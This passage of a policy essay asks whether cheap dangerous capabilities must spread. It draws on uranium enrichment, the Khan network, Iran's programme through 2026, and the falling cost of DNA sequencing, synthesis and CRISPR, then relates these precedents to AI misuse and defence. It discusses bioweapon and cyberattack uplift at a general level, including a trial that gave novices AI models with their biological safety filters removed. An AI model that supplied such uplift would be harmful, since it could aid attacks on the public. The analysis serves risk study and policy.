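Lasers could lower the cost again, because they can act on one kind of uranium without affecting the other. The American company Global Laser Enrichment plans a plant in Kentucky, but nobody yet enriches uranium commercially with lasers. Centrus Energy notes that the industry has relied on diffusion and centrifuges for the past half century.

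The market price of enrichment has risen in recent years even though the technology has not become more expensive to run. Centrifuges had lowered costs and created a large surplus of capacity, according to Neftegaz.RU. But Russia supplied about 35% of the world's capacity, and SMR Intel, an anonymous industry glossary, reports that prices rose significantly after a ban on Russian imports. Other suppliers are now expanding, including a French plant that is adding a third to its capacity, according to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. A state with its own secret plant does not pay the market price, just as people who already owned AI chips did not pay the high rents of 2026.

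### Kemp's study of centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, studied whether the need for advanced technology still keeps states from building centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined previously secret American and British studies and the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, and argued that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that his team had also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

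Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of the countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help. The two counts may use different criteria, but both are about two-thirds. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that simple homegrown programmes took two years on average.

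The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed. More countries became able to build it because their engineers and machine tools improved, and Kemp thinks the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s. A technology can therefore spread even if nobody improves it. A government that froze AI research would face the same problem, since other actors would keep getting better at using what researchers had already published.

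American officials foresaw that gas centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. A report for the Atomic Energy Commission, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. According to other documents from the archive, the United States had been trying to restrict the technology since at least 1954, when occupation authorities in West Germany blocked a sale of centrifuges to Brazil.

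Kemp concludes that governments should focus less on technology and more on why states want nuclear weapons. He would keep export controls, because they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and cause extra trouble for states that run research badly. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy (2012), likewise infers from Kemp's earlier work that technical controls alone cannot limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

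### Why cheap enrichment did not make bombs easy

A state also needs people who can organise a large project and turn the material into a working weapon. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about 17 years. If technology had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster.

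Hymans blames bad management. In many of the later projects, political leaders interfered in technical decisions and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Iraq spent about $1 billion over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium. China was poor and in turmoil, but it tested a bomb nine years after starting because the general in charge let scientists make the technical decisions. On average, the states that succeeded were poorer at the start than those that failed.

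Estimates of how many countries could build a bomb quickly may be too high for a similar reason. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that much of the technical literature ignores the political factors that affect a government's ability to develop nuclear weapons.

Kemp and Hymans can both be right if the states most able to build nuclear weapons were usually not the ones that most wanted them. Kemp studied countries that built centrifuges, several of which, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Hymans studied countries that wanted a bomb, many of which had governments that ran research badly. Kemp also says that running a research programme is still difficult.

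Hymans has only ten later cases, though, and outsiders interfered with some of them. War ended Iraq's main effort in 1991, so we cannot be sure that better management alone would have made it succeed.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built some and dismantled them. The result can be broken down as

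armed states = all states × share that try × share of those that succeed − states that disarm

Roughly 195 countries exist today, and seventeen have seriously tried to build nuclear weapons. Ten succeeded and one of them disarmed, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states. Cheaper enrichment mainly improves the chance of success for a state that tries, but fewer than one in ten have ever tried.

That low share partly reflects weak demand. Hymans argues that few leaders want nuclear weapons because the weapons' effects are too large and indiscriminate to be useful for almost any military purpose. But a government may also decide not to try because it expects to fail or fears punishment, so we can't infer from the number of attempts how much of the restraint was voluntary.

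Security guarantees gave some capable states less reason to build a bomb. Kemp thinks most states value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a bomb of their own. Montgomery lists Japan and West Germany among the states that explored building a bomb and went no further, but he also lists Sweden and Switzerland, which had no security guarantee.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, according to H-Diplo's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2024). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these other members' nuclear sites. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, counts only nine members that did or may have done secret nuclear work after joining. He thinks members value the treaty because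 it spares them an arms race with their neighbours.

Inspections deserve less of the credit, at least for the early decades. The IAEA did not know about Iraq's large secret project until after the 1991 war, and Hymans points out that bomb projects had already slowed down when inspections were still weak. A treaty also cannot stop a determined member from leaving. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

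Export controls also had gaps. After the discovery in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, extended its rules, and in 1995 it made supplies conditional on full inspections. In 2008 the group followed the United States in exempting India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The controls could not stop a competent state from building a simple centrifuge. They did more to delay states that depended on foreign parts, which were often the states most interested in a bomb.

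Governments have also used sanctions and force, but Hymans thinks force can backfire. He argues that the unfinished Iraqi reactor Israel bombed in 1981 was no real threat and that the attack prompted Iraq's secret weapons project. Cooperation between rivals may have helped more. In an ISSF roundtable, Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although they were enemies in most other respects.

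Motives probably explain the limited spread of nuclear weapons better than any technical barrier, because few of the many states that could have built centrifuges tried to build bombs. Many of those that did try were stopped by the difficulty of running a weapons programme. Supply controls added to that difficulty but could not have limited the spread alone.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the 1970s. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reports that he used them in Pakistan's own programme and later ran a smuggling ring that supplied at least Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network looks like clear evidence that nobody can contain a technology once the plans leak.

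Montgomery argues that the centrifuge plans Khan stole from Urenco slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The plans were incomplete and described a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also left out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Pakistan dropped a simpler design in favour of Khan's and took six years to complete its centrifuge, three times the average for simple homegrown programmes.

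Khan's customers had even more trouble. Libya bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant, but inspectors later found much of it still in its crates. Because the customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000, American and British agencies knew Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they traced one shipment from the factory and intercepted it at sea. Knowing the design also helped foreign agencies sabotage Iran's centrifuges.

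This does not quite show that the leak helped nonproliferation. Montgomery's comparison assumes that Khan's customers could otherwise have built something simpler themselves, which is plausible for Iran but doubtful for Libya. Pakistan did get the bomb, and Iran built a large enrichment industry from what Khan supplied. North Korea picked a better design and probably made the parts at home by 2009. Its first test used plutonium, so Khan did not provide its first bomb, but his help probably enlarged its arsenal. The evidence also comes from a network that was discovered, and a more careful supplier might have escaped notice.

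### Iran from the 2015 deal to late 2026

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges in 2014, when it was negotiating with the United States and other powers. Jenkins asked at the time whether those powers needed Iran to cut that number dramatically, given Kemp's finding that technical limits can only delay a determined state. Under the deal they reached in 2015, Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on its centrifuges, its stock of uranium and the level of enrichment. In return, other countries lifted sanctions.

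Many of these limits were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. That month, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

The bombing also disrupted monitoring. Graham and Murphy (2026) report in *Standoff with Iran over inspections cannot go on forever, IAEA chief says* that by January 2026 the IAEA had inspected all 13 declared sites that were not bombed but none of the three main sites that were. An accord to resume inspections had already collapsed. Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reports that Iran declared it void after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions.

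The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. In April, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said most of the uranium was probably still at the Isfahan complex. AP's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* describes a satellite image, taken just before the 2025 war, of a truck carrying 18 containers into a tunnel there. JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* reports that by June the agency could not confirm the size or location of the stock.

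A memorandum between the two governments that month required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). *Iran's uranium enrichment explained* (Liebergen, 2026) noted that Iran still refused to give up enrichment. Iran's foreign minister later said that fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement.

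In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. In November they still could not locate an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that the agency has never inspected the plant.

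By late November the talks had stalled. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, while Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. Interfax-Ukraine quotes Trump as saying he wanted an agreement with no end date, in case the United States had an incompetent president in 4, 15 or 20 years. But Trump himself had left the 2015 deal, and a later president could also leave an agreement that had no end date.

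Iran learned to enrich uranium almost to weapons grade despite sanctions, sabotage and export controls, which supports Kemp's view of technology. But after about four decades it has no known bomb. This fits Hymans's account of slow projects, though it may also reflect a choice to stay just short of a weapon. Hymans warned that bombing Iran could rally its scientists behind building one. Inspectors have so little access that it is too early to tell whether he was right.

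### What carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the claim that a dangerous capability must spread once it is cheap. By the 1980s, enrichment satisfied much of premises 1 and 2 for most states, yet the number of nuclear powers has hardly grown since. The settlement lasted partly because it never depended on scarcity alone, so premise 3 did not hold. This precedent is most relevant to a state that might break out of an AI agreement, because other states could offer it protection, trade and status, or threaten it, much as they did with states that might have built nuclear weapons.

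These methods work much less well on companies and individuals. A government can prosecute them, but it can't offer every potential criminal a security guarantee. There are also far more people than states. If one in eleven of the world's 195 states tried to build a bomb, there would be about 18 attempts, compared with 100 if ten million people could run a dangerous AI model and only one in 100,000 tried to misuse it.

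Commercial demand also makes AI harder to control. Reactors generally need uranium far below weapons grade, so high enrichment is a warning sign. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian nuclear programmes seldom end in weapons. But an AI model that finds security flaws for a software company can find the same flaws for a criminal. The companies that build the best models are often well run and have strong commercial reasons to keep improving them. So in AI, unlike the nuclear case, the most capable developers are also among the most eager to advance the technology, even though few of them want a weapon.

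The largest difference between enrichment and AI is probably how easily each can be copied. Khan's customers received faulty plans and used parts, and still had to build and run thousands of precise machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets an exact working copy for free. Montgomery expects a lack of skill and poor organisation to limit the spread of new technologies, including AI, though he discusses AI mainly as a tool for building or detecting nuclear weapons. Those obstacles could still hinder a group that wants to adapt a model or carry out a complicated attack, but they matter much less to someone who only has to give the model instructions.

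For now, large AI projects are easier to find than small enrichment plants because they use far more electricity. Once dangerous AI needs less hardware, inspectors would have to cover many more sites. In 2025, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility. Spending ten days a year at each of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would take 100,000 to 300,000 days, 7 to 21 times the IAEA's total.

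## Cheap DNA synthesis and gene editing as a precedent

Biotechnology is a harder test of the argument than uranium enrichment, because its tools reached university laboratories, small companies and hobbyists as well as states. DNA stores information in the order of its chemical units, called bases, which come in four kinds. Sequencing reads that order, synthesis builds new DNA in a chosen order, and gene editing changes the DNA inside a living cell. All three have become much cheaper since 2000, but at very different rates.

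### Reading DNA

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds since 2001. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, sequencing a human genome cost $95 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022. That is a 170,000-fold fall, or 1.8-fold a year on average, but the pace varied a lot.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Yearly fall |
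|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 1.5-fold |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5.5-fold |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 1.3-fold |

The steep fall came from a new kind of sequencing machine, which appears in NHGRI's figures from January 2008. Someone who extended the previous four years' trend in October 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than a dollar by early 2017, but it cost over $1,000. The highest estimates of algorithmic progress in AI also come from two or three years of data, so they could mislead in the same way.

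In his blog post *Time for new cost curves 2014*, Rob Carlson, who has collected biotechnology prices since 2000, blamed the slowdown on weak competition. Illumina dominated the market and had little reason to cut prices until a serious rival appeared.

NHGRI's figures cover staff, chemicals and machines, but not quality control or most of the data analysis, according to its *Cost Categories*. Since 2008, NHGRI has also assumed that the laboratory can use an existing human genome as a guide, which makes sequencing easier. The cost of learning something useful from a genome has therefore fallen less than the cost of sequencing it.

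### Writing DNA

The price of synthesis has fallen much more slowly. *DNA synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022) lists prices that Carlson gathered mostly by calling companies. The table compares them with NHGRI's figures for the same years.

| | 2003 | 2017 | Total fall | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human genome | $40 million | $1,015 | 40,000-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Synthetic genes, per base | $4 | $0.02 | 200-fold | 1.5-fold |
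| Short DNA strands, per base | $0.15 | $0.05 | 3-fold | 1.1-fold |

So a synthetic gene of 1,000 bases cost about $4,000 in 2003 and $20 in 2017. The trend since then is less clear. Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, updated in August 2026, puts the usual price at €0.10 to €0.30 per base, several times Carlson's last figure. Elegen, a company that specialises in long and complex DNA, once announced a price of $0.15 per base pair and now advertises $0.07 on its website (above a reprint of Pharma's Almanac's *What Are the Biggest Roadblocks Still Standing*, 2025). These prices are for different products, so they do not prove that synthesis got more expensive after 2017, but they give no sign that the earlier decline continued.

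Carlson's explanation is that synthesis is a poor business. An electronics company needs more transistors for every device it makes, whereas a company making a drug in modified cells may need only one copy of the right DNA, because the cells copy it. Total spending on synthetic DNA therefore barely grew for about ten years, even though customers ordered more of it. Many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt, and prices could rise when the survivors stop selling at a loss. Carlson sees "no technological determinism" in his curves. He thinks Moore's law was also a product of what the chip industry planned and expected.

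Premise 1 therefore depends on a market that rewards cheaper production, and AI has had a much stronger one than synthetic DNA. DNA synthesis may still become much cheaper. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, Carlson reports claims that short strands made by a newer method cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, though he finds these prices hard to verify.

### What CRISPR changed

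CRISPR, a gene-editing tool introduced in 2012, made one step of genetic engineering suddenly cheap. Older tools needed a new protein for each place a scientist wanted to cut the DNA. Heidi Ledford reported in *CRISPR, the Disruptor*, a 2015 *Nature* article, that such a protein could cost $5,000 or more. CRISPR uses the same protein every time, and a short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, guides it to the right place. Ledford put the cost of materials for an edit as low as $30, less than 1% of the price of one of the older proteins.

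Gene editing also came to require less skill. Laboratories no longer had to engineer proteins or collaborate with a laboratory that could, so graduate students began to edit genes routinely. Within a few years, a company was selling kits for editing harmless bacteria at home. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2023 study that found advanced biotechnologies now take less than five years to pass from expert laboratories to skilled non-specialists, and projected that this would fall to three and a half years by 2030.

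But a scientist still has to know which change will have the desired effect, get the tool into the right cells and check the result. The first medicine based on CRISPR won approval in late 2023, eleven years after the tool appeared. Its American list price was $2.2 million per patient, and the cost of cutting the DNA had almost no bearing on that figure.

### Skills that stayed scarce

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that know-how and organisation limited past weapons programmes more than materials did. Much of the knowledge was tacit, like the skills that Khan's centrifuge plans left out, and it often belonged to teams that had worked together for years. One new Soviet plant took years to reproduce a weapon that another site already made, even though it had written instructions and experienced staff from elsewhere.

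Secrecy made such problems worse. Managers who feared leaks kept specialists apart, so people who could have solved each other's problems never met. An illegal group would have the same difficulty, and it could not easily recruit openly, test its work or ask outsiders for advice. Large-scale production also tends to raise problems that never came up in small experiments.

Kathleen Vogel reaches a similar conclusion about newer technology in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She interviewed the scientists who had built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and found that the work depended on practical skills their laboratory had developed over many years, which their published paper did not fully convey. Many people had taken the work as proof that anyone could soon do the same from published information.

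Tacit knowledge becomes less of a barrier over time, though, as companies build it into kits and machines or sell the finished work as a service. CRISPR likewise reduced the protein-engineering skill needed for gene editing. Because historical cases reflect the methods of their time, they may overstate how much skill future methods will require. Scaling up production also matters less for a contagious disease, which spreads by itself. This is one reason many biologists think attackers have the advantage.

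### The horsepox reconstruction

The best-known evidence against relying on skill as a barrier is a January 2018 paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans. They had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA they ordered from a company. They wanted to develop a vaccine. The work reportedly took about half a year and cost about $100,000, and a World Health Organization committee noted that it had not required exceptional skill or much money or time.

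However, Evans had spent decades studying this family of viruses, and his laboratory at the University of Alberta already had the staff, equipment and permits. The $100,000 is what the project cost people who were among the best qualified in the world to do it. For anyone else, a more useful quantity is

expected cost of one success = cost of an attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a project costs $100,000 per attempt. A team that succeeds half the time would spend an average of $200,000 per success, while one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would spend $10 million. If DNA makes up half the cost of an attempt, free DNA would only halve these figures. Raising the weaker team's chance of success from 1% to 5% would cut its expected cost by 80%. The weaker team's prospects are worse than this calculation implies, because a group that lacks an essential skill may fail every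 time for the same reason.

The synthesis of horsepox virus shows that the price of DNA no longer stops a competent laboratory, but it is little evidence of how many groups are competent. That number could grow quickly if AI can supply the skill that other groups lack.

### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

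The participants attempted five tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further in the tasks they did not finish. In a later analysis that pooled the results, AI made success at a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling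 it. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 times, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%.

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

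The participants' experience fits the idea that practical skill is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the task that required the most detailed analysis, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always recognise the mistakes. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. Some skills that seem tacit may therefore be learnable from a good video.

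These results come from models that were current in mid-2025. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. The trial's participants also had an easier job than a criminal would, since they did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The trial is good evidence that the AI of 2025 did not give most novices a virologist's skills in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about people who already have some training, or about the AI of 2027.

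### From scarce DNA to screened orders

When synthesis was expensive, few people could order long pieces of DNA. As prices fell, suppliers began to screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, the supplier investigates and may refuse it. Screening works however cheap DNA is, as long as most buyers depend on a supplier.

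Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium on their own initiative in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

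But falling prices also put pressure on screening. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the fixed costs of good screening don't fall along with the price of DNA. A $10 check on an order for a 1,000-base gene would have added 0.25% to the price in 2003 and 50% in 2017. A supplier that skips the check can undercut its competitors, which is why some companies have asked for regulation. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an industry executive, warns that some supplier will eventually put revenue ahead of voluntary guidance.

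In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA companies in a letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter warned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter to the White House.

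American policy on DNA synthesis screening has changed several times. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding in April 2024, and that President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules in May 2025. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. If a researcher breaks the rules, the whole institution could become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

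The government is introducing the policy in stages, and it takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticism from three biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt objects that the policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 bases. Gigi Gronvall notes that people can alter organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch, and Drew Endy doubts that the agency responsible for testing the screening systems will get enough money.

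Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would do so, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law when NTI reviewed them in mid-November.

EU law did not yet require DNA suppliers to check customers or sequences when the Centre for Future Generations updated its account in August. The European Commission had proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025 that would introduce screening duties. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024.

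A customer refused in one country may also try another. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about unilateral action, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules. That could work for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home would lack that incentive.

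### Synthesisers in the laboratory

Screening DNA orders works only if customers can't make the DNA themselves. A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory do so, much as an open-weight model lets a user avoid the developer's checks. One such machine, DNA Script's Syntax, costs about $200,000. Three manufacturers serve nearly the whole market for these machines, which is few enough to regulate for now.

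The new American policy requires machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is promising because the control is inside the equipment and would keep working if the equipment became cheap. But as Gronvall points out, the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories but does not require it. Governments would face the same problem with AI chips if they required new ones to have built-in controls, since millions of older chips would lack them.

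The funder Sentinel Bio supports work on screening and wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also say that recent advances in biotechnology and AI mean many current screening methods need updating, and that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped. So its supporters expect to keep improving screening for as long as the technology changes.

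### Why no mass-casualty attack has happened

Nobody is known to have killed large numbers of people with synthetic DNA or an edited organism. One explanation is that price was never the main barrier. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but failed because it lacked the skill. It later killed people with a chemical weapon. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who had skill and access that cheap DNA would not have given him.

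It may also be too early to tell. If the chance of an attack were 14% a year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of no attack in 20 years. If it were 3%, 20 years without an attack would be more likely than not. Genes still cost $0.15 per base in 2014, so the relevant period may be closer to ten years, which would rule out even less. The record is therefore evidence against the most alarming predictions from the early 2000s, but it cannot show that the danger is small.

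Few people seem to want such a weapon, which would help explain the record even if more of them could now make one. Those few would still need a laboratory and practical skill. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, Matt Field of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds that people hoping to use AI to develop a biological weapon still face plenty of hurdles. One expert he quotes, however, expects the risk to be much higher within a year unless someone intervenes.

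Biotechnology gives some support to the view that a dangerous capability can stay rare after one of its main inputs becomes cheap, as long as the others stay scarce. This scarcity still protects against biological misuse of AI, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the protection was fairly strong in 2025. It protects much less against cyberattacks like those GLM-5.3 wrote against Firefox, because the model supplies much of the skill and the attacker needs no laboratory.

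## Whether defence keeps up as dangerous AI gets cheaper

Once attackers have a dangerous capability, the harm they do depends on how well everyone else can defend against it. Premise 5 of the argument is that defence does not get cheaper as fast as the capability does.

### How falling costs give a warning

Falling costs have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect lets more actors afford a given ability each year. The performance effect gives every actor a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders normally reach a new ability first and have a still better model by the time others catch up.

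Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with some dangerous ability. As costs fall, the large developer gets it, then the company and finally the individual. The table adds numbers to this example, assuming that training such a model costs $10 billion today, that budgets stay the same and that computing power per dollar grows 49% a year.

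| Actor | Training budget | Years until affordable if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Years until affordable if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $1 billion | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Company | $10 million | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Individual | $10,000 | 9.2 | 5.1 |

The individual gets the ability 7.7 years after the large developer in one case and 4.3 years after it in the other. In general,

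warning period = log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(yearly factor by which costs fall)

The starting price does not affect the warning period, because a higher price delays the ability equally for everyone. If the leader's budget grows, the warning period gets longer. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, perhaps 20 times as much as training GPT-3 three years earlier.

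In practice, the warning is often much shorter than in the table, because someone may publish or steal the leader's model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. The warning is also useless until somebody notices the dangerous ability, and Pilz and colleagues point out that some may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

### Whether the leader's advantage lasts

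Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A developer who spends more can hardly improve on that, so everyone else catches up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when this happens in general. They compare a follower with a fixed budget, who benefits only from better chips and algorithms, with a leader who also spends more every year. After t years,

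performance gap = P(bᵗ × C) − P(aᵗ × C)

Here C is the effective compute (training compute adjusted for technical progress) that the leader and follower both start with. It grows each year by a factor of a for the follower and by a larger factor, b, for the leader. P converts effective compute into a performance score. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between the two scores eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

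Every metric with a maximum score is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling and the gap between them closes. A metric without a ceiling is meek only if the score eventually grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (the proof also requires the score to grow fairly smoothly). A score that grew exactly as fast as log log C would improve only as much between 10²⁶ and 10⁵² operations as it did between 10¹³ and 10²⁶, and the gap would settle at a constant size instead of closing. If a score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute, the gap grows forever.

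The same improvement in AI can narrow or widen the gap between a leader and a follower, depending on how we measure ability. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and the leader's on 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the models succeed about 90% and 99% of the time. If both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates become about 99% and 99.9%, so the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to one. But the longest task each model can complete half the time goes from 69 to 693 steps for the follower and from 693 to 6,931 for the leader, so this gap grows tenfold.

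In chess, for example, the best programs keep getting better at beating other programs, but a program on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing by using the best program.

Many dangers depend only on whether a model can reliably do a particular task. Fogelson and colleagues mention reproducing a known software flaw and guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. Once a cheap model can do such things reliably, the existence of a better model does little to help the victims unless someone has used it to protect them. Other dangers depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and how well the attacker adapts to active defenders. A defender with a stronger model can stay ahead in those cases.

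These results concern the very long run. The gap on a meek metric normally grows before it shrinks, so the leader may pull further ahead for years. The analysis also assumes that the leader's spending keeps growing quickly, and if that growth stops, followers catch up sooner.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should use the warning period to prepare, instead of trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading indefinitely. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer":

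buffer = date when attackers can get the ability − date when defenders can clearly see it coming

Governments and companies can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the release of new open models and by testing the leading models for dangerous abilities, so that defenders know earlier what to expect. Toner does not oppose every restriction on access. She thinks export controls could limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but says they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

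Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what defenders could do with the time. They divide protective measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, which correspond roughly to three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

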